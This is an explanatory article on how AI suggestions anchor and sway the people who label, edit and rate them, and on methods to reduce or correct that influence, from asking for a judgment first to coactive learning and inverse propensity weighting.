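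Schroeder and colleagues had expected suggestions to save time, but workers spent between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers got about 12% of simple comprehension checks wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so those given suggestions had not just stopped reading. They felt more confident with suggestions and said they understood the task better. No group saw deliberately bad suggestions, so it is unclear how many errors the workers would have caught.

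A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to find the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked unaided and agreed on 27 topics. The other two started from a model's list, mostly grouped or deleted its topics, and ended up with 12. After discussion, all four settled on 20 topics. The model had missed five of these altogether, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. With so few people, differences in working style could explain much of the contrast between the pairs.

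Seeing the same suggestions can also make people agree more, which is a loss when their disagreement was informative. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, looked for this effect among 18 volunteers who marked events in surveillance videos and labelled each one normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips with an AI model's suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

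Annotators who had seen suggestions differed less about when an event began and ended, but the variety of labels they gave to events barely changed. This is a better result than in the text experiment, possibly because these annotators revised the suggestions heavily. They accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half. They deleted none, though, so the suggestions may still have determined which events they considered.

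Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that suggestions hardly changed how well annotations matched a human consensus. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built the consensus for each clip from all six of its annotations, including those made with suggestions. With only about three people per clip in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate loss of disagreement. They do not claim that all meaningful disagreement survived.

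### Why influenced answers flatter the system

Engineers often measure accuracy by checking how many suggestions people confirm. Let a be the share of cases in which the person would have given the suggested answer anyway, and q the share of the remaining cases in which the person gives way to the suggestion. If nobody who already agreed changes their mind, the measured accuracy is

a + (1 − a)·q

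The assistant that always proposes sharing matches the organiser's unaided preference in 56% of cases. About a fifth of the other organisers accept the suggestion anyway, which adds 0.44 × 0.205, or 9 percentage points, and raises the measured accuracy to 65%. If all of them accepted it (q = 1), even a system that chose its suggestions at random would score 100%.

The assumption that people who already agree with a suggestion don't change their minds seems reasonable. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed 33% of their answers when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed.

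Inflated scores can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system matches 70% of users' unaided answers, and 10% of the remaining users switch to its suggestion. Another matches only 60% but displays its suggestions so prominently that half of the remaining users switch. Their measured accuracies are 73% and 80%. A team that picks the higher score will ship the worse system, and may credit the model for an effect of the layout. Suggestions also inflate measured accuracy when users give ratings. If w is 0.35, a prediction that is a full star away from someone's own opinion appears to be only 0.65 stars off.

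Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that people confirm (precision) with the share of people's labels that the model finds (recall). GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Yet the two models scored only 0.62 against each other, so each seems to have shifted the workers' labels towards its own. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern among their specialists. When they scored the model against labels that the specialists had made with its help, its average precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to 80%.

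A higher score may partly reflect better answers, because a good suggestion can improve a person's work. A worker who reads GPT-4's list may notice a theme they had overlooked and choose a better label. We can't tell from either experiment how often that happened, because nobody outside the experiment judged which labels were right. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI help at extracting events from news reports. They conclude that language models are good assistants for this work but poor annotators on their own. A system's help can therefore be valuable even when its own answers aren't very reliable.

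To find out whether suggestions improve answers, engineers need a reference that the suggestions did not influence, which rules out confirmed suggestions. If a question has a checkable answer, they can compare the aided and unaided answers with the facts. For a matter of judgment, they can ask other qualified people to label the same items unaided, or to choose between the aided and unaided labels without knowing which is which. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found that the quality of GPT-4's labels varied considerably between tasks, even within one dataset, and they recommend validating automated labels against labels that people produced.

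### Whether opinions move as well

People can accept a suggested sentence without adopting the opinion in it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether people had adopted the opinion by asking them a question after the suggestions were gone. They had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the others used a GPT-3 writing assistant with a hidden instruction to argue for one side or the other. Each group had about 500 people, a size the team chose from pilot results to reach 80% statistical power.

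Participants who used an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side in their sentences. In the survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but most participants did not realise anything had influenced them. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

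Haste explains some of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. These figures don't cleanly separate people who were saving effort from people who were persuaded, because accepting suggestions also makes people finish sooner. But the assistant still moved the posts of the slower writers, who had ample time to write five sentences.

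Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views and deliberately made the assistants strongly biased, to find out what was possible. An ordinary assistant with a slight lean would probably have less effect. The task took about six minutes on average, so the survey shows that the change outlasted the suggestions by minutes, but not whether anyone still held the new opinion the next day.

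The experiment also shows why engineers shouldn't rely on people's memory of their earlier opinions. At the end, the team asked participants what they had believed before the writing task, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The team hadn't asked before the task because people might then have felt committed to their first answer. Comparing participants with a randomly assigned unaided group avoids both problems.

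Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since tested biased autocomplete on more contentious issues, in a study published in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Opinions moved across topics and among people of all political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

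Their most informative comparison was with people who received pre-written arguments. The suggestions moved opinions more than the arguments did, so it is unlikely that participants were only responding to new information. The researchers attribute the difference to people writing the biased view themselves when they use the suggestions, since psychologists have long found that putting a view into words can change what a person believes.

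Suggestions can also have a lasting effect on how people do a task. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, first with recommendations from a deliberately biased system and then alone. When they worked alone, they still made the system's kind of mistake. If a company collects "unaided" labels from people who used its system last week, the system may therefore still influence those labels.

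How long to wait before asking again depends on what the answer is for. If the office assistant asked organisers again the same afternoon, many would remember what they had clicked and repeat it. After a month, fewer would remember, and any remaining difference between the groups would matter more for the company's plans. But by then some organisers would have left or switched the assistant off, and if more had done so in one group than in another, the groups would no longer be comparable. The engineers should therefore ask everyone they assigned to a group, including those who no longer use the assistant, and report how many in each group answered.

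## Asking in ways that distort the answer less

The office assistant's engineers can correct for the effect of its proposals on organisers' answers, but they can also change the screen so that the proposals affect the answers less. Most such changes take up users' time or make the assistant less helpful, so a company may want to use them only for a sample of meetings.

### Asking for a judgment first

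A proposal can't anchor an organiser who has already decided what to do with the notes. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read background information and then estimated a number. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the information, and 68% of the way when they saw it afterward.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when people see an AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight recorded their own before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged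 first. The AI flagged a finding only if it was at least 60% confident. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist marked the finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the flag from the start, and by 11 among those who judged first.

Judging first took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152. But the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it, about 5% of those where they disagreed with it. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they missed some of its help. On the clearest findings, their accuracy was 4 points higher than the other radiologists' when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

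A clinic has to weigh these effects against each other because it cares about the final diagnosis. An engineer who wants unaided preferences has an easier decision, because the assistant can record the organiser's first answer before making its proposal. The engineer should store the second answer separately, since the proposal can still influence someone who has already formed an opinion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compares pathology experts' own estimates with the estimates they gave with AI advice. On average, the experts moved 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate, and they moved whether or not doing so improved their answer. They may have moved more readily than the radiologists because they could adjust an estimate slightly, while the radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer.

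Late suggestions also influence people's ideas. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, asked 247 people to propose ways of reducing plastic pollution, in two rounds. Some saw two or three ideas from GPT-4 at the start, some saw them only before the second round, and some never did. The proposals' average distance in meaning from GPT-4's ideas was 0.84 for people who saw no ideas and 0.59 for those who saw them at the start, labelled as AI-generated. Fan and colleagues conclude that late suggestions encourage more divergent thinking. But people who saw the ideas late also moved 0.23 closer to them in the second round, so only their first-round proposals were unaided. Waiting also had a drawback, because experts rated the proposals of people who saw the ideas early as the most creative.

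### Warnings and forced pauses

Asking first isn't always practical. Few organisers would write their own meeting notes before looking at the assistant's draft.

A warning takes less effort, but it seems to do little. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned topics to passages from school improvement plans. Unaided, they agreed with a language model's choices 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the model's suggestions, and was still 71% when the suggestions came with a warning to be sceptical because of anchoring. They worked fastest after the warning, perhaps because they were less careful, or because they did those documents last and had more practice. Six analysts are too few to settle whether warnings work, but warnings also failed in the recent experiments with biased autocomplete.

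Cognitive forcing is a stronger measure, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 online workers look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some workers immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, these obstacles reduced the share of answers that followed its suggestion from 64% to 48%, and raised the share that named the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Workers without any AI got it right 49% of the time, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the wrong suggestions.

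The three obstacles worked about equally well. Workers tended to dislike the designs they did best with when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the obstacles than others did, so a company that uses them will get more independent answers from some users than from others.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts to review. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to imagine changing one of its steps, and some did both. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who imagined changes accepted it most often. But no exercise did significantly better than having none, and combining the two didn't help. Participants considered imagining changes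 more helpful, so asking users which exercise they find useful is a poor way to choose one.

### Several options and no preset

When a system proposes only one thing, people have little reason to mention wishes unrelated to that proposal. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) covers search tools that start from a wish the user has stated, such as a low price, and try to discover the others. If every flat on the screen is cheap and far away, the user may never mention distance. Adding a flat that is much closer and nearly as cheap is more useful than adding a closer one at a far higher price, which the user will dismiss on price without considering whether distance matters.

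Showing several options leaves less of the selection to the system and can weaken the influence of any one option, but it gives people more to read, and the options have to differ in ways that matter. Participants in Fan and colleagues' experiment saw two or three ideas at once and still moved towards them. Since all the options come from the system, the screen should also let people enter something else.

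The designer then has to decide whether to select one option in advance. An active choice has no preset, so the person must pick something before continuing. This prevents the default effect that occurs when people leave the screen as it is. In the radiology experiment, every answer was set to "no" at the start, so we can't tell from the data whether a radiologist ruled out a finding or never considered it. Without the preset, each radiologist would have had to click 1,320 times, although only about 7% of the findings were present. A company can limit the extra clicking by requiring an active choice only for answers it plans to learn from. People without a view will also pick something if forced to, so they need a "no preference" button.

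People can actively accept a suggestion without considering it carefully. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which students received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. When students could accept everything at once, 32% did so. When they had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. That share was 16% among students who also had to write a reason for every decision. These students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who decided on each one without giving reasons. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall, so an acceptance became better evidence that the suggestion was good.

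This improvement took students more time. Excluding those who accepted everything, the median time for the eight decisions rose from two minutes to five. Many of the reasons were as uninformative as "worth adding", so slowing down may have helped more than explaining did.

### The effort of saying no

Tao and colleagues asked the student to give a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting. Many systems ask for extra work only from people who reject, which strengthens the default effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong corrected the AI less often and accepted more of its mistakes. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitude to AI was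 the strongest predictor of their performance, with sceptics catching more errors.

Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting the verdict and the correction separately. Accepting and rejecting should each take one keystroke, and someone else can supply the right answer later. Rejecting still takes more work, though, because the programmer then has to write the code, or the organiser the notes, so people will accept some suggestions that are merely good enough.

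### Learning from edits

Corrections are worth the extra effort to collect because they carry more information than verdicts. If an organiser rejects a draft of the notes, the engineers learn only that something was wrong with it. If the organiser deletes three quotations and adds two action items, the engineers also learn what was wrong and what would be better. The edited version is also an option that the system didn't choose, so the feedback is less limited to the system's own suggestions.

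Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, based a learning method on such feedback. In coactive learning, the person returns something better than what the system showed, though not necessarily the best possible version. The system describes a draft y in situation x by a list of features φ(x, y), and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It shows the draft with the highest score, receives the improved version ȳ, and changes its list of weights θ:

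θ(new) = θ(old) + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Suppose the features are the number of action items and the number of quotations, and both weights start at 0. The assistant's draft has 1 action item and 4 quotations, and the organiser's version has 3 action items and 1 quotation. The weights become +2 and −3. After the next meeting, a draft with 4 action items and 2 quotations scores 2, while one with 2 action items and 3 quotations scores −5, so the assistant shows the first. If the organiser returns a draft unchanged, the weights stay the same.

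Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove how fast this method learns. Let α be the smallest share of the possible improvement that any edit achieves. After T rounds, the average gap in value between the best possible draft and the one shown is at most

2R‖θ*‖ / (α√T)

where θ* contains the person's true weights, ‖θ*‖ is its length as a vector, and R is the greatest length φ can have. The system always shows the draft it scores highest, so a correction never points in the direction of the current weights. This keeps the length of θ below 2R√T. But each edit also moves θ towards θ* in proportion to the value the edit added. The total value added can therefore be at most 2R√T·‖θ*‖, and the total gap at most 1/α times that. Dividing by T gives the formula. No method can shrink the gap faster than 1/√T in general.

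The method works only if people's versions are better. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on Google searches by 16 students, treating clicks as edits that moved the clicked results to the top. The new order was better for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%, according to independent ratings of relevance.

Edits are still subject to anchoring, because people start from the draft and find it easier to correct what is there than to notice what is missing. Before assigning topics, Akter and colleagues' analysts worked in pairs to list the possible topics. The unaided pair found 15. The model suggested 8, and of the two pairs who started from its list, one ended up with 8 and the other, which had been warned, ended up with 11.

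Suppose an organiser who would have written 200 words receives a draft of 400 and cuts it to 300, so the anchor weight w is 0.5. A model trained to imitate the edited notes will write 300 words, which is too many. Coactive learning requires only that the 300-word version is better than the 400-word draft. If the value of the notes falls in proportion to their distance from 200 words, the edit achieves half the possible improvement, so α = 1 − w = 0.5. A coactive learner can still learn what the organiser wants, but it needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee as with full corrections.

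The greater danger is that an organiser dislikes the draft but doesn't bother to edit it. The weights then don't change, and the guarantee gains an extra term for the missed improvement. That term doesn't shrink if the organiser keeps leaving disliked drafts unedited.

This matters for language models, which can be trained on edits in several ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses edits as preferences, as examples to imitate and as a source of reward. When people anchor on the draft, the safest of these is to treat the edited version as preferable to the draft, because this only requires the edit to be an improvement. Imitating the edited version copies the draft's influence along with the improvement. Rewarding drafts that receive few edits gives a draft the user didn't bother to correct the same reward as a perfect one.

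*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) avoids the problem of neglected drafts by using GPT-4 to simulate users. The system infers a user's preferences from past edits, and some versions describe them in words. GPT-4 first checks whether a draft satisfies a hidden preference, and edits it only if it doesn't. The researchers added the first step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, even satisfactory ones. Busy people are more likely to leave an unsatisfactory draft unedited, so good results with simulated users don't show that the method would work as well in an office.

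### Starting with open questions

A system can also ask people what they want before showing them a suggestion. This avoids anchoring them on a draft and lets them raise points that the designers hadn't thought of. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they like, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what makes an email address valid. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples instead of being interviewed.

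In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions and took no more mental effort. For articles, open questions clearly beat labelled examples. Yes-or-no questions, though less open, did better than written descriptions on all three subjects. A builder might therefore start with an open question and then ask specific ones.

Concrete cases also help, because people don't foresee everything they care about. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

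Interview questions can influence people too. Asking whether someone enjoys articles about health makes them think about health. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the later judgments of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a description. They found no effect, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points on any one question.

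### Training people to fit the model

All these designs try to reduce the system's influence on the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead uses influence deliberately, to make people answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes.

In one study, participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one clip shows it picking up a coin while driving away from the goal, and another shows it heading straight for the goal without getting there. An algorithm that assumes people add up the points within a clip predicts that they will prefer the first clip. An algorithm that assumes people judge the quality of the decisions, measured by how far they fall short of the best possible play, predicts that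 they will prefer the second. If people use one standard and the algorithm assumes the other, it will learn the wrong reward.

The team tried to move people towards each standard in turn. The table shows whether their choices then fitted that standard better than the choices of people the team had not tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Adding up points | Judging decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
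| Display the relevant numbers | 39 to 43 | Better | Better |
| Teach people to use the standard | 10 | Better | Better |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Better | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Better | Slightly better, not significant |

Displaying the numbers works only if the engineers already know the reward, so it isn't practical. Teaching is practical but tiring, which may be why the harder standard did not carry over to a new game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The team replaced the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about better decision-making. But new wording can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to encourage a third standard significantly moved people towards judging decisions instead.

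The obvious objection is that this also influences the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This reply has some merit, because "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and clarifying it doesn't tell people which path to choose. Any wording will favour some interpretation, so it is better to choose that interpretation deliberately.

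However, the experiments don't show that training leaves people's own values unchanged, because the researchers taught everyone how many points each event was worth. Someone who rates chatbot answers or meeting notes brings their own values, and training could change those too. A better fit doesn't prove that the algorithm has learned the right thing. When the team taught people to add up points, their choices fitted the model better, but the reward learned from those choices led to comparatively poor play. The team could tell because it knew the true reward. If a company trained its raters to agree with its model, their choices would fit the model very well, whatever the raters actually wanted.

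Engineers who train raters should therefore explain which question to answer without using examples that favour the system's own suggestions. They should also leave a randomly chosen group of raters untrained, and check whether people without training prefer the results of the model that learned from the trained group.

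## Correcting for which suggestions were shown

A company gets answers only about the suggestions its system shows, however carefully it asks its questions. Most systems show an option mainly to people who will probably accept it, so the option's acceptance rate describes those people and not users in general.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The study compared a log of videos that the app's recommendation system had chosen with a log of videos that the app had inserted at random, keeping only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the system had chosen it and 13% when it came up at random. The two logs may also differ in other ways, such as a video's position in the feed, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

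### Weighting each response

Suppose the office assistant can offer to turn meeting notes into a task list. Project managers accept the offer 80% of the time and researchers 20% of the time. The assistant has learned this, so it makes the offer to each manager with probability 0.9 and to each researcher with probability 0.1.

| Group | People | Saw the offer | Accepted | Weight per response | Weighted acceptances |
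| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | 1,000 | 900 | 720 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 800 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 200 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,000 | 740 | | 1,000 |

The raw acceptance rate is 740 out of 1,000, or 74%. But if everyone saw the offer, 800 managers and 200 researchers would accept it, which is only 50%. Inverse propensity weighting recovers this figure by dividing each response by its propensity, the probability with which the system showed that suggestion in that situation. Each researcher who saw the offer then stands in for ten researchers. With N people in total, y = 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the estimate is

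(1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over everyone who saw the offer

To see why this works, take one person with response y and propensity p. With probability p they see the offer and add y/p to the sum, and otherwise they add nothing. Their expected contribution is p × (y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y, which is what they would have contributed if the system had shown the offer to everyone. This holds only if the propensities are correct and none of them is zero.

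Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought it to recommender systems. The researchers compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases we see the outcome only for people who received the treatment. In one test, they used a model to fill in every missing film rating, so that they had a complete set to check predictions against, and then revealed 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. Two sets of predictions were off by an average of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Judged by the revealed ratings alone, their errors seemed to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked much better. Weighting recovered the true errors almost exactly.

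They also trained models on ratings people had chosen to give and tested them on ratings of randomly selected items. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs on Yahoo and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats in a simulated shop.

### Large weights and how to tame them

In the example, 20 researchers count for 200 acceptances, so a few unusual answers can move the result. The estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the assistant made the offer to only 1% of researchers, each response would count for 100 people and the standard error would rise to about 7 points.

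Engineers can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Here the 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 360. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues in which some options rarely reached some users, the effective sample size was just 5.3% of the responses. When estimating the relative appeal of video categories, weighting with the true propensities then had an error of 0.052, compared with 0.021 for subtracting each user's average. With five times as many responses per user, the error from weighting fell by roughly half.

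Clipping limits the damage by capping the weights. Engineers often also divide by the total weight instead of the number of people, which introduces a small bias but usually makes the estimate steadier. With a cap of 5, the researchers' 20 acceptances count for 100. The weighted acceptances then add up to 900 and the weights to 1,500, so the estimate is 60%. This estimate varies less from sample to sample but is closer to the raw 74%, and a cap of 1.11 would bring it all the way back to 74%. Clipping has the same effect as overestimating small propensities. Schnabel and colleagues show mathematically that this can improve the estimate when it reduces the variability by more than it adds in bias.

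The doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model that predicts each person's response. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, adapted it from statistics to decisions such as which advertisement to show. It starts from the prediction q for everyone and uses the weighted responses only to correct the prediction's mistakes:

(1/N) × Σ [qᵢ + (sᵢ/pᵢ)(yᵢ − qᵢ)], where s = 1 if the person saw the offer and 0 if not

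Suppose a crude model predicts a 74% acceptance rate for everybody. Among the people who saw the offer, managers accepted 54 more offers than predicted and researchers 54 fewer. Dividing by the propensities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives +60 and −540. The sum, −480, spread over 2,000 people, lowers the estimate by 24 points to the correct 50%. Now suppose the predictions are right, at 80% and 20%, but the propensities are wrong. The prediction errors within each group average out to zero, so weighting them wrongly doesn't change the estimate, which is again 50%.

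If both the predictions and the propensities are wrong, the bias is the product of the two errors. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too high and the estimated propensities are 25% too high. The true propensity is then 0.8 times the estimated one, which is a relative error of 0.2. The doubly robust estimate is therefore off by 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. Using only the predictions would give an error of 10 points, as would using only the weights if the true rate is 50%.

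A good model also reduces the variability, because the large weights apply only to its prediction errors. But yes-or-no responses remain hard to predict individually, so even perfect predictions of each group's rate would only lower the standard error in the example from 2.3 points to 2.1.

### Results from recent tests

Recent comparisons are less encouraging than the early ones. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 variants of weighting and doubly robust estimation on three datasets. Most did better than an unweighted model, but usually not by much. In simulations, the standard methods became far less accurate when a hidden factor, such as a friend's tip, affected both which films people rated and how much they liked them.

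*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models rank randomly selected items. The score is roughly the chance that a model places an item the user liked above one the user did not like, so random order would score about 0.5.

| Method | Coats | Yahoo songs | Kuaishou videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weighting | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
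| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

On Kuaishou's videos, both corrections made the ranking worse, and the doubly robust model did worse than chance. ConAlign, the team's own method, has an advantage in a test on random items because it trains partly on responses to random items. Still, most other methods that used such responses also beat plain weighting on the songs and videos.

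The Yahoo result is compatible with that of Schnabel and colleagues, who nearly halved the error on the same songs, because they measured how close the predicted ratings were, not whether the songs were in the right order. People mostly rate songs they like, so a model trained on their ratings predicts scores that are too high. Lowering all the scores by the same amount reduces the error without changing the ranking. In the audit of Kuaishou's logs, removing differences between users and taking the overall level from the random videos likewise reduced the error in category averages by 80%, but raised the rank correlation with the random videos only from 0.78 to 0.79. A company that needs to estimate how often suggestions are accepted may therefore gain more from a correction than one that needs to rank them.

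Inaccurate propensities probably explain some of the failures. Engineers who haven't recorded propensities have to estimate them, often from an item's popularity. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* that this tends to underestimate how often people encounter obscure items, for instance through friends or their own exploring. Responses to those items then get too much weight. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes choosing suitable propensities as a major unsolved problem. A company that chooses its suggestions by a known random rule can avoid this problem by recording the probability of showing each one.

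### What to record

The system has to make the record when it chooses what to suggest. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that stores the situation, the option chosen and its probability, then adds the response when it arrives. A log of suggestions should also include the other options available, whether the suggestion was visible on the screen and for how long, and how long the person took to respond.

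Small mistakes in the log can ruin the correction. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes pin an important story to the page in place of the system's choice. Typical systems record only the editors' story, so the stored probability may belong to the article the system chose, which nobody saw. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns about logs that store a link to a user's profile instead of a copy. If the profile changes later, engineers no longer know what information the system had when it chose.

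A model that learns from responses as they come in may also temporarily favour clickbait, because people click on sensational headlines quickly. Agarwal and colleagues' service therefore waits the same amount of time after every decision before passing the result to the learning algorithm. The office assistant could wait two days after every offer, since a busy organiser may not respond sooner.

Engineers can then check the weights by comparing the people who saw each option. After weighting, these groups should be similar in age, job and everything else on record. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) accepts a standardised difference below 0.20. Groups that pass this test may still differ in ways the company never recorded.

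### Options the system never shows

If the assistant never makes its offer to researchers, their propensity is zero and weighting can't correct for their missing reactions. The log is equally compatible with all researchers accepting the offer and with none accepting it, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A model could predict how researchers would react, but only by extrapolating from what managers did. Nothing in the log would lead the next model trained on it to try the offer on researchers either.

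The system therefore has to explore by sometimes showing options other than the one with the highest predicted score. A simple rule, called ε-greedy, picks an option at random with probability ε and the highest-scoring option the rest of the time. With two options and ε = 0.2, the highest-scoring option appears 90% of the time and the other 10%, as in the example. Alternatively, the system can show higher-scoring options more often while giving every option some chance of appearing.

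Exploration may do users little harm if it is rare. When engineers at JetBrains switched off their filter to collect data, users disliked the result. Kuaishou instead inserts a random video at a random position in a small share of its feeds, and does so permanently. In a live test of ConAlign, which learns from these insertions, the number of daily users rose by 0.07% and total watch time did not change significantly. But the test measured the benefit of the new model, not any harm from the random videos.

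Random exploration doesn't have to choose every option with equal probability. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, calculate in advance how often to ask each question to make the answers as informative as possible. If only one question in a hundred reveals whether people care about length, and all of them are asked equally often, most of the answers won't help to learn that. But their method may never ask some questions, and it then relies on a model to predict those answers from the others.

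Some options are too risky to try at random. For example, the assistant shouldn't propose sharing notes from a meeting about someone's illness just to see what happens. The engineers should exclude such meetings from the experiment and say that their estimate doesn't cover them.

### When people don't respond

Someone who ignores a suggestion has not necessarily rejected it. They may have missed it, put off the decision or been busy with something else. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise notes that the absence of a click doesn't imply dislike.

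Suppose the assistant makes an offer to 1,000 organisers, of whom 200 accept, 100 decline and 700 do nothing. Counting silence as rejection gives an acceptance rate of 20%, and leaving out the silent organisers gives 67%. Without further information, the share who would accept if they had to answer could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

Recording what people saw narrows this range. If 400 of the silent organisers never opened the message, their silence is not evidence of what they thought of the offer. The other 300 may still have meant to come back to it, so a separate "not now" button would help distinguish postponing from declining.

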